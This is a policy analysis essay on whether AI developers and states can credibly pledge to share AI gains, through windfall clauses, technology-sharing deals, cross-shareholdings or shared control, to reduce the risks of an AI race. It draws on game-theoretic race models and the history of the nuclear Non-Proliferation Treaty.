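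### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

States have long faced a similar problem when they try to convince others that they mean no harm. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives three reasons why this seems harder than convincing an adversary that they are willing to fight.

Changes in power affect promises and threats in opposite ways. A weak but rising state has to cooperate with stronger ones whatever its aims, so its good behaviour reveals little about how it will act later. A hostile state has particular reason to behave well, because opposition now could stop its rise. By contrast, a rising state that is willing to fight today will be even more willing once it is stronger, so its threats remain believable. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. China cooperated with American-led institutions, but American observers couldn't tell whether it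 accepted the existing order or was waiting until it could change it.

A leading AI developer is like a rising state in this respect. It may make generous promises while it needs investors, staff and the goodwill of governments, but those promises are weak evidence of what it would do once it needed that support less.

Yoder's next reason is that reassurance is often risky for honest states. A leader who publicly vows to fight, and means it, loses nothing by the vow because she never has to back down. But a peaceful state that reduces its army to prove its good faith may expose itself to attack. Many peaceful states therefore send only weak signals, which hostile ones can copy.

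Making a promise public doesn't easily make it credible. A leader who backs down from a threat may lose support at home, but voters who distrust an adversary may not mind if their leader breaks a promise to it. Yoder cites experiments in which the public penalised broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Allies might punish a broken promise, but only if they disapprove of the breach, the promiser needs them, and they can leave the alliance without too much harm to themselves.

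Domestic pressure best protects pledges to people at home, which do least to slow a foreign rival. If an American developer promised money to American citizens and then withheld it, they could vote for politicians who would tax or regulate the company. But few Americans might object if the broken promise had been to China.

It is still difficult to work out which interest a state's behaviour reflects. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States cares far more about some of these than others. A state with threatening aims will encourage the harmless explanation. When states bargain over a known dispute, they instead have an incentive to reveal which issues they value most, since each wants concessions on those issues. An AI developer might share its revenue but withhold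 its best models, and it could be doing so to protect the public from dangerous technology or to protect its own dominance. A rival worried about power would learn little about the developer's motive from the shared revenue.

Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance. A declining state could limit its cooperation with a rising state regardless of how the rising state behaves, so that a hostile one would gain less by pretending to be friendly. It could also withdraw from a region and watch how the rising state uses its new freedom. Both methods require the declining state to still have something to withhold or concede. More generally, Yoder argues that a state has reason to reassure another only while the other can harm it. In a race, the laggard has that power as long as it could still overtake the leader, and loses it when the leader wins.

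### Power and intentions after victory

Advanced AI could shift power further and faster than anything in Yoder's examples. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if AI gave it overwhelming power. The paper doesn't discuss promises to share wealth or technology, so applying its analysis to them is an inference. But both kinds of promise would have to be kept when the promiser may have become much stronger.

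The "power shift problem" is that today's evidence and incentives may not carry over to a time when AI has made a country too powerful for others to restrain. The country's conduct before then is a poor guide to how it will act afterwards. Penalties may also stop deterring it, because a sum that seems huge now could be trivial to a much richer country.

For example, if d is 0.2, a fine of $100 billion a year would be just about enough to make the firm with $5 trillion in profits honor the windfall clause. If its profits reached a tenth of the same world economy, or $26.8 trillion, it would owe about $4.8 trillion a year, and the fine would have to be nearly ten times as large.

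They also describe a "type shift problem", in which intentions change. New people may take charge, or the same people may want different things once dominance is within reach. In the race model, this means d may rise after victory. A winner that valued its gifts at 80 cents on the dollar when it signed might later value them at 50 cents. The penalty needed to make it keep a pledge of half the prize would then rise from 10% to 25% of the prize.

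Patell and Guest show formally how such doubts can defeat a promise that would otherwise work. Country B must decide whether to start a war before country A becomes dominant. War would cost B an amount c, and A's abuse of its dominance would cost B a larger amount, V. B is sure that A is restrained today, but thinks there is a probability p that it will turn aggressive by the time it is dominant. The expected cost of waiting is pV, so B waits only if

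p ≤ c/V.

If domination would be ten times as bad as war, B can accept at most a 10% chance that A will change, and a smaller chance if domination would be even worse.

A promise to share is harder to keep than a promise not to attack. In Patell and Guest's model, a restrained country gains nothing from abusing its power, so it loses nothing by keeping its word. A winner that has to give money away loses τd even if it wishes its rivals well. But a rival that wrongly trusts a promise to share may lose only the payment and perhaps its chance of winning, while a country that wrongly trusts a promise not to attack could lose its independence. A rival might therefore accept more doubt about a promise to share than about a promise not to attack. This advantage disappears if losing the race would itself put the rival at the winner's mercy.

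Patell and Guest also question whether anyone would punish a dominant country for breaking its word. American voters might not object to a broken promise to an adversary if the United States appeared to benefit. Countries usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a sufficiently powerful country might no longer depend on the others. However, Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that concern for reputation can make assurances credible. That result is more favourable to assurances than the experiments Yoder relies on, but none of these experiments involves a country with overwhelming power.

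A firm is easier to punish than a state, as long as the firm's government remains more powerful than the firm. Courts can enforce a contract, regulators can withdraw permissions, and legislators can tax what the firm refuses to give. A state that wins the race has no such authority above it. The sceptical argument is therefore stronger for promises between states, while for firms it depends on whether winning would put them beyond their government's control.

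### How much doubt a pledge can survive

The sceptical argument is weaker if rivals don't need to be certain of payment. In the race model, the payoffs of winners and losers change in proportion to τ, so a pledge that all firms think has an even chance of being kept works like a certain pledge of half the size. Partial trust brings a roughly proportional part of the benefit. In the main case, a fully trusted pledge of half the prize (with d = 0.2) cuts the risk of disaster from 22.9% to 13.2%. If firms see an even chance of payment, the risk is 18.4%, and if they see a one-in-five chance, it is 21.2%.

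Patell and Guest make a similar argument about war. Adversaries may doubt that AI can bring overwhelming power, that the United States is about to gain that power, or that it would use the power against them. If so, a promise that makes them only slightly more confident might be enough to prevent an attack. They may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to hold only until they do.

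A pledge can produce some of this partial trust without revealing anything about the developer's character. If rivals already believe that some developers keep their promises, a pledge commits the honest ones to sharing, and rivals can count on receiving at least part of what was pledged. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

How much this helps depends on how often people keep promises they would gain by breaking. If winners kept their word as rarely as Charness's players did in the prisoner's dilemma, about one time in ten, a pledge of half the prize would lower the risk only from 22.9% to 22.1%. Students playing for small sums are a poor guide to what a company or government would do with trillions of dollars, but the incentive to break the promise would be similar.

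Uncertainty about who will win gives competitors a reason to make their promises enforceable, though it doesn't enforce them. Before a leader emerges, each competitor might lose, so each can benefit from an arrangement that would force the winner to share. Bova and colleagues think this gives firms a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit. But the opportunity may be brief. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, the United States and China could agree to share while neither knows which will develop superintelligence first, but once one has it, that country would have no incentive to share its power.

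Reputation might also keep some value after victory. Patell and Guest doubt that it would become worthless, since even a dominant country might prefer prospering in a world that trusts it to ruling as a tyrant. They think this probably wouldn't be enough on its own to make a promise of restraint credible. But a promise to share could require less. A winner that still needs customers, staff and trading partners might well value its reputation at 2% of the prize, which would be enough to enforce a pledge to share a tenth of the prize if d is 0.2.

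Great wealth could also make paying easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that when the gains from AI are enormous, decision-makers might care less about securing a slightly larger share. In the race model, this would lower d, so a smaller penalty would be needed. But the same wealth would make fines and lost business matter less to the winner.

Reputation is most likely to make the winner keep small pledges, and those do little to slow the race. For the winner to keep a pledge of half the prize at the same d, its reputation would have to be worth a tenth of everything it had won, at a time when it might depend on other people less than ever.

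## The view that rivals must receive something before the race is won

On the third view, a laggard should ask for its reward during the race, because it can hurt the leader only while it could still overtake it. A flow of technology, a stake in the leader's company or a share of control over its AI might work where a promise of later money fails, because the recipient would still have some way to respond if the leader stopped cooperating.

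Stafford and Trager (2022) model this view mathematically in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they aren't building weapons. Stafford and Trager study a deal in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees to stay out of the race.

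### A deal that the laggard can end

Two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. The leader starts some number of discoveries ahead, and this number is the gap. Every period follows the same steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. If a discovery takes a state past a certain threshold, that state has built "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, and nobody has any further moves. The states don't know in advance where the threshold lies.
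4. If nobody has reached the threshold, the state that is ahead decides how many of its extra discoveries to share.

Each discovery brings a benefit in every later period. A state that has a discovery to itself gets the whole benefit, and if both states have it they get half each. The leader therefore gives up half the benefit of a discovery permanently by sharing it. The first state to build transformative AI gets a further reward in every later period, while the other suffers a loss.

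Without a deal, both states do research, though in some cases a laggard drops out if it falls too far behind. Under the deal, the laggard does no research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing permanently.

The leader gains because it is now certain to win. The laggard gains knowledge without any research costs, and it receives only discoveries that the leader has already tested. Accidents also become rarer because only one state does research.

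The main difference from a sharing pledge is that the winner owes nothing after the race. The laggard accepts that it will lose and suffer the consequences, but by then it has already been compensated with knowledge that the leader can't take back.

### Neither too close nor too far behind

Stafford and Trager illustrate the deal with a numerical case:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of researching for one period | 1 |
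| Chance that a period of research yields a discovery (ν) | 0.4 |
| Chance that the leading state's next discovery is transformative AI (θ) | 0.1 |
| Benefit of each discovery per period (α) | 0.9 |
| Winner's reward per period (w) | 1 |
| Loser's cost per period (κ) | 4 |
| Expected accident cost to each state, for each state doing research (λφ) | 0.25 |
| Value today of receiving 1 in the next period (δ) | 0.95 |

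Both states keep the deal if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader prefers to race. The next table shows what each state gains by keeping the deal instead of breaking it. The figures are not in the paper but follow from its equations.

| Gap | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal |
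|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | −4.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 5.8 |
| 4 | −1.2 | 7.8 |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A leader that withholds a discovery keeps an extra 0.45 in every later period, which is worth 8.55 today, but it also restarts the race. At a gap of two discoveries, the new race would reduce the leader's payoff by 9.35, so it shares. At a gap of three, the laggard is less of a threat and the race would reduce the leader's payoff by only 8.05, so it withholds the discovery. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

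Higher stakes can make such a deal easier. If the loser's cost falls from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts the deal at every gap, but the leader always breaks it. Even at a gap of one, a new race would reduce the leader's payoff by only about 7.4, which is less than it gains by withholding. When the loser's cost is 4, the same race would reduce the leader's payoff by about 11.7. The leader shares because it fears losing. Higher stakes also make the laggard more eager to race, but a laggard far enough behind still prefers the deal. So if the stakes are high enough, both states accept the deal at some gap.

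The outcome also depends on the everyday benefits of AI (α). If these are small, a laggard that is far behind gives up on its own, so the leader doesn't need to share anything. If they are somewhat larger and accidents are costly, the leader may share to keep the laggard from causing accidents, no matter how far ahead it is. If they are very large, no deal is possible, however large or small the gap.

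The deal can hold even in versions of the model where one state can't observe what the other is doing. But it depends on neither state being able to predict when the race will end, because each new discovery by the leader has the same chance of being the decisive one. If both knew that the next discovery would win the race, the leader would have no reason to share the one before it. The laggard would foresee this and might start racing earlier.

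The laggard's threat to return to the race may also be weaker than its recent progress suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models mutual restraint between two countries. In its model, a laggard six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the spread of the leader's ideas. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. If one country secretly resumed its work, the other would have to respond before it fell too far behind. In one example, the two countries can rely on a timely response for only about 19 months.

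### Why payments of money can unravel

Suppose that the leader keeps its discoveries and instead pays the laggard in every period to stay out. Suppose also that a laggard five discoveries behind would give up the race without being paid. The arrangement can then fail as follows:

1. The leader goes on making discoveries and the laggard makes none, so the gap grows.
2. Once the gap reaches five, the leader stops paying, because the laggard would stay out anyway.
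3. At a gap of four, the laggard knows that one more discovery will end the payments. It returns to the race while it still has a chance.
4. At a gap of three, the leader expects the laggard to return soon whatever it receives, so the leader stops paying then.
5. The laggard foresees this as well. The same reasoning leads back to the first payment, and the two never make a deal.

Sharing technology keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard constant, so the laggard can still threaten to race and the leader still has a reason to share.

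Payments can still work if discoveries are rare, because the laggard may then expect to be paid for a long time, even at a gap of four, and so stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology works and paying money fails when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

They also find cases in which only money works. Their numerical case appears to be one, if the leader can pay in every period and money is worth the same to both states. A laggard that is very far behind still gains about 3.4 per period by duplicating the leader's discoveries, because it gets half of their benefits. After subtracting 1.25 for research and accidents, it is about 2.2 better off. Its research leaves the leader about 3.7 worse off, counting the lost benefits and the accidents. Both would therefore be better off if the leader paid the laggard 3 per period to stop its research.

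The leader would keep paying, because stopping would save it 3 once but restart a race in which it would lose more than that. Under the technology deal, it has to give up 8.55 at once whenever it makes a discovery, which it would be more tempted to withhold. Payments fail only if the laggard would eventually give up on its own, and here even a hopelessly distant laggard would keep doing research if the leader stopped paying.

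A sharing pledge is more exposed to default than these payments, because the whole sum falls due after the laggard can no longer respond. If everything is paid at the start, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Regular payments during the race avoid both problems as long as the laggard's threat lasts.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a sharing bargain

States have tried this kind of bargain with nuclear technology. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that didn't have it. Many of those countries objected that this would permanently divide the world into countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them, and they wanted something in return. The superpowers revised their draft, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation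 of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in June 1968.

Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to facilitating the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for those purposes (official text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). In return for these benefits, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA.

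Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. Several of the objecting countries were on a 1958 American list of states that could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had reason to offer them something. Most other countries were far enough from a bomb to find help with nuclear energy more attractive than pursuing one. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was such a bargain. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it also shared technology with some non-members. Stafford and Trager reply that the offer of help was still essential to winning over the other countries, whatever the American government intended.

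The clearest evidence that assistance drew countries into non-proliferation agreements comes from the years after India's 1974 nuclear explosion, when most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) examined individual governments' decisions and found that the offer of nuclear technology helped persuade them to join. Membership also gives a government more to lose if it later decides to build weapons. The bargain thus became stronger once recipients could lose the benefit by staying outside, much as the laggard in the model loses its flow of discoveries if it races.

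About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Civilian assistance can't fully explain this restraint, because many countries that gave up the option had powerful allies to protect them. Stafford and Trager name Egypt and Ukraine as countries where assistance seems to have mattered.

Assistance also spread the means to build weapons. Stafford and Trager cite research by Kroenig, Fuhrmann, and Brown and Kaplow suggesting that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons and eventually acquire them. Some of these countries may have asked for help because they already wanted a bomb, so the correlation probably overstates the effect of the help. Fuhrmann also found that joining the NPT makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. These findings are compatible with those of Gibbons, because reactors and training make a bomb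 easier to build while the treaty gives a country more to lose by building one.

The bargain weakens when a recipient can find another supplier. Gibbons (2021) observes that Egypt arranged Russian and Chinese help for a reactor at El Dabaa despite refusing to conclude an Additional Protocol, which would have subjected it to stricter inspections. A leader in AI would face the same problem if a laggard could get similar technology elsewhere without promising restraint.

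*Atomic Inducements* (Volpe, 2017) considers what the United States could offer allies not to develop enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce material for both reactor fuel and bombs. Volpe argues that an offer is likely to work only at the earliest stage, before a country has built facilities that are expensive to give up. It might persuade Saudi Arabia or Jordan, but probably not Japan or South Korea. This fits the model's prediction that a close laggard will refuse. Volpe also warns of moral hazard, since countries may take up sensitive technology, or threaten to, in the hope of being offered something to stop.

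The treaty's members, including the winners, also promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, wording that Gibbons calls a "watered down" response to demands for a firm commitment. Members still disagree about disarmament, Khotcholava (2026) writes in *The fault lines that persist six months on*. Their 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, and regional disputes had also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022, according to Goodman (2026) in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. A country can withhold fuel or training from a member that breaks its word, but countries without nuclear weapons have little to withhold from those that have them.

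Such a bargain is harder with AI in one respect. Suppliers of nuclear technology can provide a reactor and refuse to provide enrichment. In Stafford and Trager's model, the discoveries that the leader shares are earlier steps on the same path to transformative AI, so a laggard that breaks the deal resumes the race further ahead than it was when it signed.

### Stakes in a competitor

Shares in a company are partly an early benefit and partly a promise. The holder has them before the race ends and can sell them or perhaps vote with them, but most of their value would arrive only if the company won. Shares could help slow a race if competitors held them in one another. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI supports charitable work but gives rival developers no financial interest in OpenAI's success.

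The race model of Bova and colleagues can be adapted to show what such cross-holdings might do. Suppose that two firms each own a fraction h of the other, and that enmity between them (e) concerns only profits. The winner then passes he to the loser. The winner's payoff becomes 1 − he and the loser's 1 − e + he, so

effective enmity = e(1 − 2h)/(1 − he).

If enmity (e) is 0.5 and each firm holds 25% of the other, effective enmity falls to about 0.29, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.7. A pledge to give half the prize to causes that both firms like fairly well (d = 0.2) has almost the same effect. Cross-holdings require only half as large a transfer because every dollar that leaves the winner goes to the loser, whereas a gift to charity benefits both equally.

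| Fraction each firm owns of the other (h) | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster in the main two-firm case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 22.9% |
| 10% | 0.42 | 19.6% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 13.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |

The effect is smaller if the competitors fear each other's power as well as profits. If profits account for only half of the prize gap, holdings of 25% narrow it by a quarter instead of half.

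Some links of this kind already exist. A reader commenting on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* points out that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia have considerable exposure to Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Google owns DeepMind and also has a stake in Anthropic, a competitor. These investments have not stopped the companies from racing, although the stakes are mostly one-way and the investors bought them to make money, not to slow the race.

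Bostrom (2025) extends the idea to states. He proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and that investors all over the world be free to buy their shares. Foreign governments, including those of America's rivals, could buy them too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Anyone could share in the gains by buying ordinary shares with one vote each, but shares that carry more influence, with ten or a thousand votes, could be available only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI.

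A rival that buys shares at the market price doesn't depend on anyone's generosity. It gives up some money if its own developers win and gets a return if the American company does, which narrows its prize gap from both ends. However, buying new shares would give the company more money to race with. Another commenter suggests that governments buy only shares that other investors already own, so that the company receives none of the money.

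The rival would still have to trust the United States not to seize the company or cancel foreign shareholdings once the stakes became enormous. Bostrom suggests several protections. The government could promise in laws and treaties not to nationalise the company. The company could place data centres and copies of its AI models abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. Wealthy and influential Americans would also own shares, so they would have their own reasons to oppose expropriation.

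His most unusual suggestion would give foreign states a way to respond inside the United States. A group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the company's data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending signed approvals. No single country could shut the data centres down, but two thirds of the group, for instance, could keep them shut until satisfied that the company was respecting their rights. This resembles the laggard's threat in Stafford and Trager's model, but the shareholders wouldn't need to be able to win the race themselves. The threat would last only as long as the company depended on data centres that required these approvals.

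Bostrom doesn't expect shares to end the race between states. He writes that the participation now available is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though it might make those projects slightly smaller or less urgent. Even a country that had large investments and fully trusted the United States to respect them could fear that the American government would restrict exports of the best AI. Bostrom thinks shares might be enough to persuade rivals to stop if everyone could see that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe, or if one American company were so far ahead that competing with it was obviously futile. He defends the proposal mainly by arguing that a national project closed to foreigners would give rivals even stronger reasons to race.

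### A share of control

Money and monitored access to AI systems can make a country better off without making it much stronger. The case for also sharing power depends on how much the leader asks for in return. If China agreed to an American request to stop developing the most advanced AI, it would give up its best protection against American dominance. It might worry that the United States would later break the agreement and leave it with nothing. Access to an American AI system wouldn't reassure it much, because the United States could switch it off. A veto over important decisions, or possession of the technology itself, would be harder to take away.

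The two sides could also begin with reversible steps. China could halt its most advanced project without dismantling it, and restart it if the United States failed to deliver. This would preserve the threat that makes technology-sharing work in the model, though the threat would weaken if the project stood idle for years.

Sharing control may require changing the AI as well as the institutions around it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that competitors feel pressure to race when a single system is hard for them to control together, since each wants to decide how the technology is first used. It proposes designing systems that take into account the beliefs and values of several users. If competitors could rely on having a say in the first powerful system, they would care less about who built it.

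Intelsat, an international consortium founded to build a satellite communications network, shows how states might divide such control. Its members invested in the network and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The United States dominated it at first and gradually accepted a smaller role. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on this example but combines it with a monopoly on developing AGI. The monopoly matters because shared control of one project doesn't stop states from starting others, as the Soviet Union and its allies did when they stayed out of Intelsat and built their own system, Intersputnik.

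An attempt to put nuclear technology under joint control failed over the order of concessions as well as over trust. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the negotiations around the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its means of responding to those bombs first and rely on an American promise to give them up later, and it refused.

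### Lost leads, leaks and competition law

Sharing technology early can make a race more dangerous by shortening the leader's lead. In the race model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. If sharing cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, enmity has to fall from 0.5 to 0.25 to keep safety at 0.4. Stafford and Trager's deal avoids this by keeping the gap constant, but real developers would find it hard to tell how much a particular discovery helps a laggard catch up. A promise to share money later doesn't shorten the lead.

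A laggard that catches up may also create a new danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only once it has caught up with the leader. Sharing too much could therefore lead to two states using unsafe technology instead of one.

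Shared projects are harder to keep secret. Bostrom warns that an international laboratory with staff from many countries would struggle to stop anyone from stealing its ideas or models before they were safe to use. Selling rivals shares in a developer can carry less of this risk, because an investor needn't see the technology. The American committee that reviews foreign investments can already cap a foreign holding or restrict the investor's votes and access to information. Such limits protect secrets, but they remove the influence that would make a stake reassuring to a rival government.

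Competition law is a further obstacle for firms. Customers usually benefit when companies compete hard, and cross-holdings weaken the incentive to do so. Regulators would normally try to stop a leading developer from compensating a competitor for staying out of the market. *ARCHES* warns that companies sharing control of AI could collude at the public's expense, and suggests that governments may first need better ways to oversee such cooperation. In the single-company version of Bostrom's proposal, one AGI company would buy up its competitors, and the American government could agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. Developers that wanted to trade technology or shares for restraint would probably need similar permission, which a government might refuse if it wanted its own firms to race ahead of another country's.

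## Would rivals slow down if they believed the pledge?

Handing over technology, shares or control during a race is difficult and sometimes dangerous, so a promise to pay later would be useful if it led rivals to slow down. Sceptics doubt that rivals would believe such a promise, but even a rival that did might keep racing, either because the money would go to people it doesn't care about or because it wants something money can't buy.

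### Complete and partial belief

In the race model of Bova and colleagues, every firm is certain that the winner will pay. A pledge of half the prize to causes that the firms like fairly well (τ = 0.5, d = 0.2) then cuts the risk of disaster from 22.9% to 13.2% in the main two-firm case. Suppose instead that all the firms expect the winner to pay with probability q. A loser gets 1 − τd − e(1 − τ) if the winner pays and 1 − e if it doesn't, which averages to

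1 − (qτ)d − e(1 − qτ).

The winner's average payoff is 1 − (qτ)d. Replacing the doubtful pledge with a certain pledge of qτ would not change either rival's average payoff, so doubt has the same effect as a smaller pledge.

If q is 0.4, a promise of half the prize has the same effect as a fully trusted promise of a fifth. Effective enmity is then 0.42, and the risk of disaster falls only from 22.9% to 19.4%, a little over a third of the reduction that full trust would bring. Bova and colleagues don't model partial belief. This calculation and the later ones that use their model follow from their equations but don't appear in their paper.

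A developer could try to offset rivals' doubts by promising more. If it promised the whole prize and rivals still saw a 40% chance of payment, the risk would be 15.4%. But a winner has more reason to break a larger promise, so rivals would probably trust it less. If doubling the pledge halved their trust, the risk would stay at 19.4%.

A pledge works best when the laggard both trusts the leader and expects to keep its own promise. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.72 if both firms would honour the pledge. If the laggard trusts the leader completely but would keep everything if it won, winning would be worth 1 to it instead of 0.9, while losing would still be worth 0.65. The laggard is then more tempted to overtake, so the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.57.

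### Gifts that a rival dislikes

A laggard that hasn't made a pledge is in the same position as one that plans to break its pledge, because either would keep the whole prize if it won. This is the usual situation today. The promises by Anthropic and its founders, for example, don't depend on rivals making similar ones.

A one-sided pledge changes only what the laggard gets by losing. This payoff is 1 − e without the pledge and 1 − e(1 − τ) − τd with it. The pledge raises the payoff only if d is smaller than e, meaning the laggard would rather see the money go to the chosen causes than stay with the leader. The table shows a one-sided pledge of half the prize when enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2.

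| Laggard's donation enmity (d) | Value of losing | Prize gap | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

In the last row, the pledge makes the race more dangerous, even though the laggard fully believes it. This can't happen when both firms have pledged to support the same causes and would keep their word, because a laggard that overtook the leader would have to pay for those causes too.

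Rival states may be especially likely to dislike where the shared gains go. OpenAI's reported proposal to give the US government a stake would give some of the gains to China's main competitor, and the Chinese government might prefer that private shareholders kept the money. It might value an equal payment to everyone on Earth more, since roughly a sixth of the money would go to people in China. However, the managers and investors of a rival laboratory would personally receive almost nothing from such a payment.

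### Managers who control the gifts

A pledge could also make winning more attractive by letting a firm's leader choose which causes receive the money. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO Could Worsen AI Race Dynamics* (2023), the pseudonymous writer Larks argues that a windfall clause would in practice transfer money from a firm's investors to its managers. A founder who runs a company might own 10% of it and be able to spend only that share of the profits freely. Under a clause that gives away half the profits, he might control how the firm distributes that half, and could direct it to political projects, though not to personal luxuries.

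Ben West, a commenter, put the argument in numbers, and Larks agreed with the summary. Without the clause, the chief executive gets 10% of the profits to spend on anything. With it, he gets 5% to spend on anything and 50% to spend on charity. He gains from the clause if he values control of a charitable dollar at more than ten cents of his own money. For a hired manager with 1% of the shares, the threshold would be one cent.

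The clause could also make losing the race worse. A rival's chief executive probably has savings in the stock market and would profit a little from the winner's success, but the clause would reduce that profit. The winner would also spend trillions of dollars on causes that he might oppose. Technology executives are often politically active and disagree with one another, so Larks expects the prospect of such spending to make them race harder.

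West replied that the original proposal would give the money to a trust outside the developer's control. Larks accepted this but said the criticism was about how firms would probably carry out the idea. Larks knew of no firm that had set up a binding trust, and expected managers to heavily influence who ran one. Another commenter, Misha Yagudin, asked whether board supervision would help. Larks thought it would prevent gross abuses but leave managers free to choose between causes, because many technology companies have weak boards or founders with extra votes.

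West also suggested letting shareholders distribute the windfall in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would reduce chief executives' incentive to race, but noted that shareholders who already give to charity could cut their other donations, so the clause would change little for them.

The objection is strongest against promises that leave the choice of causes open, as the plans of Anthropic and OpenAI still do. Larks would prefer that firms name the recipients in advance, ideally all naming the same ones. The winner's managers would then gain no special influence, and all competitors would know what they were being asked to accept. But Larks finds none of the possible recipients ideal. For example, equal cash payments to everyone could be hard to carry out, and payments to investors in all the AI firms would probably violate antitrust law.

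### Investors who avoid the clause

A firm that pledges to share its gains may find it harder to raise money. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern, because investors could get higher returns from a competitor that hadn't signed. The firms most willing to share would then be less likely to win the race.

How much a pledge lowers the value of a firm's shares depends on how much of that value comes from the chance of a windfall. If the windfall accounts for 5% of the firm's value and the firm pledges half of it, the shares lose 2.5% of their value. If the windfall accounts for 60%, the same pledge lowers their value by 30%, and the firm has to sell about 43% more shares to raise the same amount. The firms most likely to win the race would therefore lose the most by signing alone.

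Losing investment can cancel the safety benefit of a one-sided pledge. In the earlier example, pledging half the prize to causes the laggard likes raises the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.57. If investors responded by moving money to the laggard, and this cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.14, the leader's safety would fall back to 0.40.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the firm could meet its obligation in shares instead of cash. It could later sell new investors preferred shares, which would have a better claim to the windfall profits than the shares set aside for charity. The clause would then have less effect on the value of those investors' holdings.

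Exempting new shares makes the promise easier to escape. Suppose a firm with 100 shares pledges half of the profits belonging to those shares, then issues 900 exempt shares. It now owes only 5% of its total profits. Paying in shares without such an exemption does little to help investors, because it costs them about as much as paying the same value in cash. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend further economic analysis and concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

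Bova and colleagues' assurance contract deals with the problem more directly. If the clause binds only when every competitor has signed, investors can't avoid it by choosing a competitor. They could still back a new developer, or move their money to a different industry, which would slow the whole race.

### Rivals that want power

Sharing profits can close only the part of the prize gap that comes from profits. Suppose that profits make up half of what the competitors are racing for and power makes up the rest. If rivals fully trust a promise of half the profits, it works like a pledge of a quarter of the prize, and the risk of disaster falls from 22.9% to 18.4%. If they think there is only a 40% chance of being paid, the risk is 21.2%. Even a fully trusted promise of all the profits would leave half of the gap in place.

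The windfall clause leaves control of AI with the winner. Even if a firm paid in shares, O'Keefe and colleagues would make those shares non-voting to avoid legal problems. Non-voting shares would suit a charity that needs income, but not a rival that wants a say in how the winner uses its technology.

Some governments want to be able to develop and regulate AI for themselves. Dennis and colleagues warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that accepting shared benefits could work against this aim. A country that relied on a leading state's promise might be more dependent on that state and more vulnerable if it later withdrew the benefits. Such a country could lose more by slowing its own programme than any likely payment would make up for.

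How a race turns effort into victory may matter too. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states competing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. A sharing pledge makes victory less valuable but doesn't make a small lead less decisive. They also find more danger when the eventual loser has a larger effect on safety relative to the winner. In Bova and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions affect safety, so a pledge has to influence fewer decisions.

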